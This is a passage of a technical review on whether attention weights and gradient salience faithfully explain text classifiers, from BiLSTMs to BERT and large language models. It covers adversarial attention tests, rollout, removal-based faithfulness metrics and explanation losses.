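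In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used an easier test of attention by checking only whether the weights identify the hidden states that matter, not which words those states represent. They trained classifiers on three sets of reviews and one set of questions sorted by topic, each with five or ten labels. To remove a position, they set its attention weight to zero and rescaled the others to add up to 1.

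Serrano and Smith found that removing the most heavily weighted position usually affected the output more than removing a random one, and most of the exceptions were near ties. But the effect was often tiny. Some of their models apply a final attention layer to whole sentences, typically ten or fewer per text. In 84 to 90 per cent of texts, depending on the dataset, the predicted label stayed the same whether the top sentence or a random one was removed. They suggest that the evidence is spread over the text. For example, a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences.

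They therefore removed positions in ranked order until the label changed. A good ranking should put the decisive positions first, so that the label changes after few removals. They compared ranking by attention weight with a random order and with rankings by two other quantities: the gradient of the predicted label's probability with respect to each attention weight, and the product of that gradient and the weight.

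The one-layer example from the previous section illustrates the test. Suppose the model labels a text by the sign of its output, which is −0.065. Word 3 ranks first by attention, but removing it lowers the output to −0.19, and the label changes only when word 2 is also removed. Word 2 ranks first by gradient, and removing it alone changes the label by raising the output to 0.24.

The trained models showed the same tendency. In ten of the 16 that combined information from several positions before the attention layer, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order for more than half the texts. In all 16, the texts where the gradient order needed fewer removals outnumbered those where the attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1. Ordering by the product of gradient and weight often worked slightly better still. These results show that the size of a weight is an incomplete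 guide to its effect. They are not direct evidence for gradient salience, because Serrano and Smith's gradients stop at the attention layer and so rank hidden states rather than words.

No ranking produced short explanations for recurrent models with attention over individual words. In many texts, Serrano and Smith had to remove most of the positions before the label changed, although the softmax had concentrated the weight on a few. They had to remove far fewer when they replaced the recurrent network with one that combined only neighbouring words, and fewer still when each hidden state represented a single word. With single-word states, attention ranked positions about as well as the gradient did, or better. These results support Jain and Wallace's suspicion that recurrent networks spread the evidence from a few words over many hidden states. Leaving out context avoids this, but models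 with a single attention layer over individual words were 3 to 6 percentage points less accurate than their recurrent versions.

### The reply and its four tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation experiments convincing but objected to the alternative weights because the model never produced them. Jain and Wallace detached the attention component, which had been trained together with the rest of the model, and treated each weight as a free number. They also ran a new search for every text. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens, so the search could adjust 179 weights to reproduce a single output. Wiegreffe and Pinter find the search's success unsurprising and don't consider it evidence that any model would attend that way to all its texts.

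Their other objection is that attention may provide an explanation even if it is not the only one. If a review contains two damning phrases and either would be enough for a negative label, a heatmap that highlights only one is incomplete but not false.

They proposed four tests, and ran them on the binary classification tasks with an LSTM like the one in the original experiments.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's simplest test gave every position the same weight and retrained the model. This lowered F1 from 0.964 to 0.960 on news articles and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the baseball and hockey posts. They concluded that the two datasets were unsuitable for the dispute, because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", and dropped them. Neely and colleagues later got a similar result on five datasets, where learned attention changed a BiLSTM's accuracy by less than 1 percentage point. These results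 limit what the shuffling experiments prove about attention in general, but a heatmap of attention weights still explains little about a model that performs nearly as well without them.

Next, they trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values, to measure how much attention varies without an adversarial search. On SST, the models settled on similar weights, which makes the very different weights found by the search look artificial. On discharge summaries without diabetes, the weights varied widely between models, so finding very different weights there was less remarkable. This variation is a useful baseline for judging how different two heatmaps are, but it doesn't show whether attention weights are faithful, because models with different starting values may really rely on different words.

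For the third test, they transferred the LSTM's attention weights to a simpler model that processes each word separately and has no access to its neighbours. If the weights were arbitrary, they should not help. The fourth test used training to look for misleading attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second LSTM to imitate the predictions of the first while making its attention as different as possible, with the loss

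L = TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ · KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

where ŷ and α are the predictions and attention weights of the adversarial model (a) and the original (b). TVD, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the predictions are, and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how different the weights are. A higher λ puts more emphasis on changing the weights. Because one set of parameters has to produce the weights for all texts, the adversary has much less freedom than the original search. They also transferred its weights to the word-by-word model. The table gives the F1 scores, with λ = 0.001 for the adversary.

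| | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned attention | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| LSTM, adversarial attention | 0.690 | 0.938 | 0.815 | 0.905 |
| Word-by-word model, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word-by-word model, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Word-by-word model, weights from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
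| Word-by-word model, adversarial weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's weights helped the word-by-word model on every task, even more than weights that model learned for itself. They must therefore carry information about which words are useful for the label, and Wiegreffe and Pinter are right that they are not arbitrary. But weights can help a second model without showing what the first model relied on. The LSTM may have given "riveting" a high weight while drawing its evidence from a hidden state that also contained information about the rest of the sentence. It had also read the whole text before setting the weights, so they may have passed some information about context to the word-by-word model.

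The adversary's results support both sides. On IMDb, it classified as well as the original LSTM, at 0.905, with attention weights that differed from the original's by an average of 0.62 out of a possible 0.69. With smaller values of λ, Wiegreffe and Pinter obtained adversaries for all four tasks whose weights differed by at least 0.4 and whose F1 was within 0.01 of the original's. They concede that attention is fairly easy to manipulate, though their trained adversaries altered it less than the separate search for each text did when both changed the predictions equally. However, the word-by-word model scored 0.700 with the IMDb adversary's weights, well below its score with equal weights. The exception was anaemia, where most of the summaries have the positive label and the adversary's weights stayed closer to the original.

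Wiegreffe and Pinter take the poor transfer as a sign that adversarial attention loses something the original had learned. But the adversarial LSTM may also show that a heatmap can misrepresent which words a model used, even when training produced the heatmap in the ordinary way. The LSTM labelled reviews accurately while attending to words that were nearly useless on their own, which was possible only because the hidden states at those positions contained evidence from other words. A BiLSTM could satisfy an explanation loss on attention in the same way.

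Tutek and Šnajder make a different criticism of the adversarial test. An adversary that has to copy the original model's predictions must also copy its mistakes, which may push it towards the same patterns in the data and so towards similar attention weights. The difficulty of finding different weights would then be partly a product of the test. They add that without knowing which words in each text are relevant, nobody can tell whether very different weights are misleading or also reasonable.

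### Which claims survive

Much of the disagreement comes from conflating whether a trained model's output depends on its attention weights with whether the model could have learned alternative weights. Shuffling the weights is a fair test of dependence even though the model would never produce the shuffled weights, just as removing a word is a fair test of its effect even if the remaining sentence is ungrammatical. In many of Jain and Wallace's texts, the output did not depend on the weights, and the reply does not overturn this result. Testing whether a model could have learned the alternative weights requires a trained adversary. Such tests showed that a model often can, though with less freedom than the original search suggested.

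The argument that an explanation need not be the only one is stronger for plausibility than for faithfulness. A heatmap that only has to give people a sensible reason for the label can be one of several. But Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves accept that requiring a single explanation is meaningful for someone who wants to know which words led to the prediction. If very different weights give the same prediction, the weights alone do not show how the model got from the words to the output. Jain and Wallace allow that there may be several valid explanations, but hold that the model should then highlight all of them. A developer who trains on rationales needs the stricter standard of faithfulness, because the explanation loss already makes the heatmap plausible.

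The title *Attention is not Explanation* therefore overstates the result. The experiments show only that heavy attention on a position in a BiLSTM is weak evidence that the model relied on the word there. Attention was considerably better evidence in models whose hidden states represented single words, and on a task with a few decisive words. The reply shows that learned attention usually favours informative words, which is a reason to expect plausible heatmaps but not faithful ones. AIhub's *explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020), which summarises the reply, warns against a one-size-fits-all stance and encourages researchers to run the tests in their own setting. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) introduces the wider debate. In 2024, Lopardo and colleagues still saw no definitive theoretical support for either side.

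### Tying hidden states to their words

Tutek and Šnajder looked for the reason a BiLSTM tolerates such different weights, and for a way to change it. Because attention weights add up to 1, the logit of a binary classifier with a linear final layer is itself a weighted average,

logit = Σᵢ aᵢ (w·hᵢ + b),

where hᵢ is the hidden state at position *i*, and w and b belong to the final layer. The bracket is the logit the model would produce if all the attention went to that position. If the three positions in a text have logits of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, every possible set of weights gives a probability between 0.87 and 0.89. The search for alternative weights then succeeds wherever it looks.

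BiLSTMs came close to this situation. Tutek and Šnajder calculated the probability that each position would give to the predicted label on its own. A neutral word should give about 0.5, but the average over all positions was 0.71 on SST and 0.89 on news articles, so even words like "the" supported the label. They attribute this to the classification objective, which gives the network no incentive to preserve the identity of each word, so a hidden state can discard its own word and encode the prediction for the whole text instead.

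Their remedy is a word-level objective, an addition that keeps each hidden state close to the word at its position. They tried several versions:

- *Concatenation* attaches the word's embedding to its hidden state, and a close variant adds the two together.
- *Tying* adds a penalty on the squared distance between each hidden state and its embedding, averaged over the text.
- *Masked-word prediction* hides 15 per cent of the words and trains the network to recover them as well as classify the text.

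They then shuffled the attention weights of the trained models. A larger drop in F1 means the prediction depends more on how attention is distributed. The table gives F1 in per cent and, after the slash, the drop in percentage points.

| | SST | IMDb | Baseball or hockey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified BiLSTM | 84.2 / 5.0 | 88.3 / 13.4 | 90.9 / 14.1 |
| Concatenation | 83.7 / 4.7 | 88.3 / 14.0 | 91.3 / 28.2 |
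| Tying | 83.5 / 18.0 | 87.1 / 43.3 | 91.4 / 43.2 |
| Masked-word prediction | 82.8 / 15.6 | 87.5 / 26.5 | 91.5 / 66.0 |

Tying and masked-word prediction made the models much more dependent on their attention weights and lowered F1 by at most 1.4 points on these tasks. Tying also lowered the average probability for a single position to 0.59 on SST and 0.62 on news articles. Concatenation had little effect on two of the three tasks, probably because it preserves the word without removing anything else. The hidden state can still encode the prediction for the whole text, and the final layer can use that part and ignore the embedding.

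The drop in F1 is evidence that attention matters to the prediction, which is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful heatmap. Tutek and Šnajder acknowledge that their methods are not foolproof and that datasets with marked rationales are needed to find out when attention is reliable. They define a faithful heatmap as one that concentrates on the words a human reader would consider relevant, which is closer to a definition of plausibility.

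Other researchers have tried to repair attention by making the hidden states in a text less similar. Neely and colleagues describe one such method, by Mohankumar and colleagues, which raised the correlation between attention and integrated gradients. They object to treating the higher correlation as proof of faithfulness. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* found that methods designed to repair attention also made other attribution methods agree better with each other. It suggests that when hidden states mix many words, gradients as well as attention may fail to separate the words' contributions, because the gradients pass through those states on the way back to the input. If so, a word-level objective could help developers who constrain either gradient salience or attention.

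The benefit may shrink as networks get deeper. In a preliminary experiment, Tutek and Šnajder stacked up to three LSTM layers below the attention layer. On IMDb, the drop from shuffling fell from 13.4 points with one layer to 1.4 with three in the unmodified model, and from 43.3 to 21.3 with tying. The pattern varied across tasks and methods, and masked-word prediction sometimes had its strongest effect with three layers.

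## Testing how faithful each signal is in a transformer

The recurrent models in the attention dispute had one attention layer, so each text had a single set of attention weights. BERT-base has 12 layers of 12 heads, and each of the 144 heads computes its own weights for every position. A developer has to choose among these weights or combine them before testing whether they are faithful. Gradient salience doesn't require this choice because backpropagation runs through all the layers to the embeddings, but that does not guarantee that it is faithful. Several tests can compare the faithfulness of the two signals on a trained model, and their results for transformers differ from those for recurrent networks.

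### What changes when attention is stacked

A transformer can depend on its attention weights far more than a BiLSTM does. Neely and colleagues compared DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, with a variant whose attention weights were all equal. On MNLI, DistilBERT reached 77.9 per cent accuracy and the variant 59.9 per cent. On film-review sentences the gap was only 2 points. This suggests that attention matters when a model has to compare two sentences.

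The weights are also harder to interpret because each layer mixes the vectors that the next layer receives. For *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", the answer depends on "key". They replaced each word with an unknown-word token and compared the effect on the prediction with the attention the word received from the classification token. The rank correlation was 0.69 in the first layer, −0.11 in the third and 0.29 in the last. In the upper layers the weights were almost uniform, possibly because the vectors at all positions carried similar information.

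Vectors also differ in length, so equal weights need not mean equal contributions. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the output of an attention head as

y = Σⱼ αⱼ f(xⱼ),

where αⱼ is the attention weight and f(xⱼ) is the vector at position *j* after the head's learned transformation. They ran BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Commas, full stops and the separator token, which marks the end of a paragraph, received remarkably large weights but contributed little, because their transformed vectors were short. For the separator, the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words.

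Researchers call positions that collect weight in this way attention sinks. Kobayashi and colleagues' results support an earlier suggestion that attending to the separator allows a head to have no effect. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when nothing in the text is useful to that head. A heatmap of raw weights would make the separator look important.

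### Norm-weighted attention and rollout

Kobayashi and colleagues propose norm-weighted attention as a remedy, replacing αⱼ with the length of the weighted vector, ‖αⱼf(xⱼ)‖. This reduces the scores of sinks and also reflects how BERT discounts common words, which raw weights do not reflect. Rarer words tended to have longer transformed vectors f(xⱼ) (rank correlation 0.75), whereas attention weights were unrelated to word frequency.

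Norm-weighted attention corrects for the size of a vector but not for how later layers use it, so it can give a high score to a word whose vector is irrelevant to the output. In the one-layer example above, where the head leaves the embeddings unchanged, the three words score 0.18, 0.35 and 1.33. Word 3 still ranks first, although removing it has the smallest effect, because its vector is long but points in a direction that does not affect the readout.

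Attention rollout addresses the mixing between layers. Abnar and Zuidema average the heads in each layer *l* into one matrix Wₗ and combine it with the identity matrix I, which represents the residual connections:

Aₗ = 0.5Wₗ + 0.5I

Multiplying these matrices from the top layer down to the first gives the rollout. Each entry is the sum of the weights of all paths from an input word to a position in the top layer, where a path's weight is the product of the weights along it.

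Suppose a two-layer model processes "not good". In layer 1, the position of "good" gives a weight of 0.8 to "not" and 0.2 to itself, while the other positions attend only to themselves. In layer 2, the classification token gives 0.9 to "good" and 0.1 to "not", so "good" appears nine times as important as "not" if we look only at the last layer. Rollout also includes the residual connections. With these, "good" takes 0.4 from "not" and 0.6 from itself in layer 1, and the classification token takes 0.45 from "good" and 0.05 from "not" in layer 2. Rollout therefore gives "good" 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27 and "not" 0.45 × 0.4 + 0.05 = 0.23. The two scores are nearly equal because much of the information at the position of "good" came from "not".

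On the verb task, rollout raised the last layer's correlation with the effect of replacing words from 0.29 to 0.71. The improvement was much smaller for DistilBERT, a pretrained model, after training on film reviews: its correlation with gradients rose from 0.09 to 0.13.

Rollout assumes that information moves in proportion to attention weights, so it leaves out the lengths of the vectors and the feed-forward networks between attention layers. For this reason, *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats it as a description of how information is exchanged through attention, not of how the hidden states develop. Rollout also doesn't use the model's output, so its scores are the same whichever label a developer wants to explain. It is less suited to models like GPT-2, where each position cannot attend to later ones, because this biases the scores towards the start of the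 text. *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to a generative model and reported a mean average precision of 23.1 on a question-answering dataset, compared with 73.7 for a method that manipulates attention and measures the effect on the output.

### Removing the highest-ranked words

If a ranking is faithful, removing its top words should damage the prediction, and keeping only those words should preserve it. Two scores from *ERASER* (2019), a collection of datasets with human rationales, measure this. Let p(x) be the probability of the predicted label and R the top *k* per cent of words:

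comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without R)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(R alone)

High comprehensiveness is good, but sufficiency is better when low, despite its name, because a low value means the top words alone nearly reproduce the prediction. Researchers usually average both scores over several values of *k*.

For example, a model could compute the logit of "positive" by adding +2 for "riveting", +1 for "accomplished", −1 for "painful" and 0 for "film". The total is 2, so the probability of "positive" is 0.88. The table shows the scores of three attribution methods that each rank a different word first. For each method, R contains only its top-ranked word.

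| Top word | Probability without it | Comprehensiveness | Probability from it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| riveting | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| film | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| painful | 0.95 | −0.07 | 0.27 | 0.61 |

Averaging over many words can hide the problem in the last row, where "painful" influences the prediction but counts against it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, check for this directly by removing the word with the largest absolute score and seeing whether the probability moves in the direction the score's sign implies. If the score is positive but the probability rises, the explanation is a violation. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency barely differed between texts with and without violations, so they cannot replace this check.

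Liu and colleagues applied all three measures to models with simple attention, mostly LSTMs and convolutional networks, and to two transformers. The table gives averages over datasets and models.

| | Comprehensiveness, simple attention | Comprehensiveness, transformers | Violation rate, simple attention | Violation rate, transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.060 | 0.028 | 0.425 | 0.468 |
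| Raw attention | 0.248 | 0.136 | 0.309 | 0.454 |
| Norm-weighted attention | 0.257 | 0.146 | 0.244 | 0.423 |
| Rollout | – | 0.073 | – | 0.434 |
| Gradient×input | 0.310 | 0.090 | 0.121 | 0.501 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.370 | 0.120 | 0.095 | 0.419 |
| Attention × its gradient | 0.359 | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.287 |

In the simpler models, both gradient methods beat raw attention on both measures. In the transformers, raw attention had the higher comprehensiveness, and gradient×input got the direction wrong half the time. Rollout traces the paths through all the layers, but its comprehensiveness was only about half that of the last layer's raw weights, and its violation rate was only slightly lower. The best method overall multiplied attention weights by their gradients in every layer and combined the results. It had a comprehensiveness of 0.318 and a violation rate of 0.212.

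These transformers answer questions about images, so the results may not carry over to text classifiers, but Liu and colleagues did find that adding layers to text models increased violations for almost every method. The gradient norm, which they did not test, is never negative, so like raw attention it cannot show whether a word raises or lowers a label's probability. An explanation loss on either score would therefore not penalize a model in which "riveting" lowers the probability of a positive label, and only the classification loss would discourage it.

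The sign and size of the gradient each improve attention as a signal. On Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses, raw attention had a violation rate of 0.31. Multiplying it by only the sign of the gradient reduced the rate to 0.16, and by only the size to 0.15, presumably because a different word then ranked first. Multiplying it by the complete gradient reduced the rate to 0.02.

### An early attempt to repair attention

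In *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) placed a single attention layer on top of each of five networks, including the transformer BERT. They then removed words in ranked order until the predicted label changed. The table gives the share of words they had to remove, averaged over five datasets and two types of attention. A lower share means the ranking is more faithful.

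| Ranking | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Attention × its gradient | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Gradient×input | 0.41 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Effect of omitting each word | 0.42 | 0.44 |

Whether attention or gradient×input is more faithful again depends on the network. Gradient×input beats attention for the LSTM but gives the least faithful ranking for BERT. Integrated gradients, computed here with a baseline of zeros, also lose most of their advantage for BERT.

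To improve attention, Chrysostomou and Aletras multiplied each attention-weighted vector by a learned score for the word itself, which was the same wherever the word occurred:

c = Σᵢ aᵢ s(xᵢ) hᵢ

Like the word-level objectives of Tutek and Šnajder, the idea gives the model information about each word that does not depend on its context. With the simplest version, the product of attention and gradient changed BERT's label using 29 per cent of the words, down from 52 per cent. F1 stayed within about 3 points of the unmodified models.

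Part of this gain may come from a change in the models rather than better explanations. The modification also reduced the number of removals needed with gradient×input, integrated gradients and word omission in most cases. A model that changes its label more easily will make every ranking look better. Chrysostomou and Aletras's main comparison is between a modified model's attention and an unmodified model's gradients, so it cannot separate the two effects. Their method also did not change BERT's internal attention heads.

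### Planting a known shortcut

The removal tests have no independent record of which words mattered. The planted-token test of Bastings and colleagues provides one by inserting made-up tokens into copies of some texts and having those tokens decide the labels. A developer can repeat the test on any classifier. The altered copies enlarged each dataset by 20 per cent, which was enough for the models to learn the shortcuts and lowered their accuracy on ordinary texts by at most 0.6 percentage points on average.

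How well a method finds shortcut tokens depends on the type of shortcut. Besides single tokens, Bastings and colleagues used a token that determined the label only if another special token was present, and a pair whose order determined the label. To stop the model from reacting to any unfamiliar token, they also put one token of each pair into ordinary texts without changing the label. They ran LIME on BERT with up to 3,000 altered versions of each text. It found 98 to 100 per cent of the single tokens but only 59 to 88 per cent of the tokens in two-token shortcuts, so a test with only single tokens would have overrated it.

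They also recorded how far down the ranking one must go to find all the planted tokens. For two-token shortcuts in the BERT toxic-comment classifier, the average depth was 2, the best possible, when tokens were ranked by gradient norm, and 70 or more when they were ranked by the mean of the derivatives. This depth is useful for judging signals for an explanation loss, because the loss depends on the scores of all the words in a rationale, not just the highest.

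For BERT, the gradient norm is the only signal in this comparison with strong evidence in its favour. Gradient×input did poorly here and in both removal tests. Bastings and colleagues did not include attention, so their result doesn't show that the gradient norm would beat it. A developer who has already trained the models can add raw attention, norm-weighted attention and rollout to the comparison with little extra work. An unsigned norm can do so well because a method scores well on this test by finding the decisive word, whether or not it gets the sign right. The tested predictions also rest on one or two tokens, and a method that finds those may be less accurate when the evidence is spread over a whole review.

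### How the tests can mislead

Removing words creates texts unlike anything in the training data. If half the words of a review are missing, the predicted probability may fall because the evidence is gone or because the remaining text is ungrammatical. A high comprehensiveness score can therefore partly reflect the effect of unusual input. This problem is worse for sufficiency, which requires a prediction from only the top 5 per cent of the words.

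How a word is removed also affects the results. Liu and colleagues deleted words, replaced them with the mask token or set the attention to them to zero, and averaged the results. Averaging makes the results depend less on any one procedure, but reporting the three separately would also show whether the ranking of methods changes. In the planted-token experiments, LIME usually worked better on BERT when it replaced words with the unknown-word token than with the mask token. Bastings and colleagues suspect this is because the mask token appears during BERT's initial training but not during its training on the classification task.

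Different methods rarely agree on rankings in transformers, so looking for agreement is seldom a way around these problems. Neely and colleagues compared integrated gradients with DeepLIFT, which also measures contributions relative to a baseline. On film-review sentences, Kendall's τ between their rankings was 0.87 for a BiLSTM but 0.05 for DistilBERT. The low figure does not show which method, if either, is wrong for DistilBERT.

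Agreement between methods also doesn't prove that a ranking is right. Gradient×input and integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros both did poorly on BERT, yet they found exactly the same share of planted tokens in every test. A developer without planted tokens to check against could have taken this agreement as confirmation.

### Attention in large language models

Researchers studying large language models have moved from testing whether attention is faithful to identifying which heads are faithful. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) gives the example of a model answering a question about field goals in a football report. One head in layer 19 concentrated on the distances 27, 21 and 25, which the answer mentioned, while heads in layers 6 and 25 attended to apparently unrelated words. Averaging the weights across all heads therefore mixes useful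 weights with useless ones.

Their method, AT2, learns a coefficient θ for each head *h* in each layer *l* and scores a word by

sᵢ = Σ θₗₕ aₗₕᵢ,

where the sum runs over all heads and layers, and aₗₕᵢ is the average attention to word *i* while the model writes the answer. To learn the coefficients, they hide random halves of the text from the model and record how much the probability of its answer changes. They then adjust θ until the summed scores of the visible words predict those changes. With 2,000 examples and 32 removals for each, this costs about 64,000 forward passes, but only once per model.

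Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on three models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, on tasks such as summarising news and answering questions. AT2 predicted the effects of removing words or sentences better than either the L1 gradient norm or average attention, and about as well as methods that repeat many removals for every new text. Average attention was particularly poor for one of the models, Phi-3.5-mini. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked nearly as well as coefficients learned on the task itself. Scoring a new text took less than an eighth of the time of a backward pass, so attention can be both faster to compute and more faithful than the gradient norm once removals have shown which heads to use. However, these tests again measure faithfulness by the effect of removal, which carries the same risk of unnatural inputs.

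How well gradient methods perform in these models also depends on the task. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compares methods that rank a model's attention heads and feed-forward networks instead of words. On four tests of subject–verb agreement, gradient×input scored almost the same as integrated gradients. On four arithmetic tasks, gradient×input scored 0.14 each time, while integrated gradients scored between 0.91 and 1.20. A method that passes on one task may therefore need testing again on another.

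Heavy attention to a word doesn't necessarily explain why a model uses it, because attention may be just as heavy when the model avoids the word. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) prompted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct not to use a particular word in its answer, across 2,500 prompts. The model paid more attention to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90 per cent of the cases where it used the word and 93 per cent of the cases where it avoided it. The difference lay mainly in the last six layers, where the feed-forward networks promoted the forbidden word more strongly in the failures and attention suppressed it less. Attention weights show neither effect, since both depend on the content of the vectors. Rana averaged the weights over heads and studied only one model, so an individual head might still separate failures from successes.

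*Warranted Attention* (Yu and Ha, 2026) adds a gate that controls how much of each passage's attention-weighted vector reaches the prediction. The gate multiplies the vector by a value between 0.05 and 1, which the model learns from the task alone. In a test of selecting evidence for questions, the average gate was 0.89 for passages that supported the answer and about 0.5 for distractors. Attention had therefore given weight to passages whose content was better suppressed. The score for ranking the supporting passages rose only from 0.911 to 0.914, so the ungated model evidently handled most of the irrelevant material in later steps.

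Learned head coefficients would be an appealing basis for an explanation loss because they are differentiable in the attention weights and take little computation, but they describe a fixed model. When training changes the parameters, a head may start to do something else, and the coefficients may no longer predict the effect of removing words. A developer would have to relearn them during training, which would require more removals, or accept a signal that may have been faithful only before the constraint was applied.

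## Training with a constraint on gradient salience

To train with gradient salience, a developer has to decide which words the explanation loss applies to and what gradients those words should have. Researchers have tried penalising large gradients on irrelevant words, negative gradients on rationale words, and any departure from a target score. Each of these losses fails to penalise some models that still rely on the wrong words.

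### Shrinking the gradients of irrelevant words

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, penalise the gradient on every input that people have marked as irrelevant:

L_expl = Σᵢ (mᵢ · ∂/∂xᵢ Σₖ log pₖ)²

Here mᵢ is 1 for an irrelevant input and 0 for any other, the reverse of a rationale. The probability of label *k* is pₖ. The constraint shrinks irrelevant gradients instead of enlarging relevant ones because even a relevant input can have a small gradient when the model is confident, and nobody knows in advance how large that gradient should be.

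Their clearest test used images of handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The square's shade revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network got 99.6 per cent of the training images right but only 55 per cent of the test images. With a penalty on the gradients for the square's pixels, the network got about 96 per cent of the test images right, the same as when it was trained without squares. In a toy dataset where two rules separated the labels equally well, the network always learned the rule about the corner pixels until the researchers penalised the gradients for those pixels. Penalising them in about 5 per cent of the training images was enough to make the network switch to the other rule, and 50 images were enough if every training batch contained some of them.

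Validation accuracy is a poor guide for choosing λ if the validation data contain the same shortcut as the training data. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ until the two loss terms are about equal in size. Being off by a factor of ten did little harm, but a much larger λ reduced the network's accuracy to chance.

There is less evidence for text. Ross and colleagues tested only one text task, telling posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and had no annotations of irrelevant words for it. They trained a model, penalised the words with the largest gradients, and trained again. The most influential words changed each time and accuracy on the training posts mostly stayed high, but test accuracy was unstable. The network's input also represented each word as a single weighted count, so each word had one derivative rather than the hundreds it would have with an embedding.

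### Requiring positive gradients on rationale words

Since annotators can seldom say that a word is irrelevant, Ghaeini and colleagues apply their loss only to rationale words:

L_expl = Σᵢ max(0, −zᵢ Σⱼ ∂f/∂xᵢⱼ)

The inner sum adds up the derivatives over all entries *j* of the word's embedding. Only a negative sum adds to the loss, and it adds more the further it is below zero. They trained convolutional networks with this loss applied to the embeddings and two later layers. For two of their datasets, ACE and ERE, the task is to decide whether a sentence reports an event. For the other two, it is to decide whether a sentence from a children's book contains the word missing from a query. The table gives percentages before and after they added the loss.

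| | F1 | Rationale words with a positive sum | Relative fall in true positive rate when those words are removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 71.3 → 73.0 | 61.6 → 99.3 | 32.6 → 40.9 |
| ERE | 85.8 → 86.6 | 51.6 → 99.8 | 15.4 → 19.1 |
| Missing names | 64.3 → 64.7 | 52.3 → 98.2 | 60.4 → 61.8 |
| Missing common nouns | 42.8 → 43.1 | 47.8 → 99.1 | 57.4 → 60.4 |

The explanation went from little better than chance to almost perfect, while the effect of removing the words grew by 1.4 to 8.3 points. The form of the loss probably accounts for much of this difference. The sum of the derivatives measures how the output responds when every entry of the embedding rises by the same small amount, which does not correspond to any change of word. In the planted-token tests on BERT, the mean of the derivatives, which differs from the sum only by a constant factor, was the worst of the plain gradient scores.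 The loss is also easy to satisfy, because a classifier that relies mainly on an actor's name incurs no penalty if the sum for "riveting" is even slightly above zero.

### Setting a target for each word

Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, compare integrated gradients with a target:

L_expl = Σᵢ (aᵢ − tᵢ)²

The sum covers only words on a chosen list, aᵢ is word i's contribution to the "toxic" label, and tᵢ is the target for that contribution. Because integrated gradients have a sign, the developer can ask for a word to count towards a label or not to count at all.

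They used comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. An ordinary convolutional network gave "I am gay" a toxicity probability of 0.915 and "I am straight" 0.085. With a target of 0 for words that name social groups, the probabilities became 0.141 and 0.144. To test this more widely, they filled in sentence templates, varying only the group name. In the table, AUC is the chance that a toxic sentence scores higher than a harmless one. The last column sums the absolute differences between each name's false positive rate and the overall rate.

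| | F1 on real comments | AUC on templates | False positive differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.728 | 0.885 | 2.77 |
| Group names replaced by one token | 0.607 | 0.930 | 0.00 |
| Target of 0 for group names | 0.752 | 0.952 | 0.01 |

Swapping the name in a fixed sentence tests the classifier's predictions directly, so it gives better evidence than a new heatmap that the classifier's reliance on names has changed. The test covers only the names and sentence patterns that the researchers chose. Liu and Avci also acknowledge that the classifier now ignores a group name even when someone uses it as an insult.

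They then set a target of 1 for a list of toxic words, to help a model with little training data. The average contributions they report for five of these words stayed below 0.15 with 1 per cent of the data and ranged from 0.40 to 0.67 with 5 per cent. Accuracy rose substantially at both sizes, but the benefit faded as the data grew, and the model still had to catch up with a simple rule that flagged any comment containing a listed word. The target is part of the problem, because integrated gradients add up to the change in the output, which is at most 1 for a probability. Two toxic words in one comment can therefore both reach 1 only if other words count heavily against the label.

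### Losses for imperfect word lists

Huang and colleagues designed their losses for rationales that miss important words and include unimportant ones. They start from a *base loss* that assumes a perfect list, on which every rationale word matters equally and no other word matters. For a text with *k* rationale words, each should have a salience of 1/k:

L_base = Σ (sᵢ − 1/k)²

Here and below, the sum runs over the rationale words. Salience adds up to 1, so if every rationale word reaches its target, the other words in the text have zero salience.

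The *order loss* assumes only that rationale words matter more than the others. It compares each one with *m*, the highest salience outside the rationale:

L_order = Σ [min(sᵢ/m − 1, 0)]²

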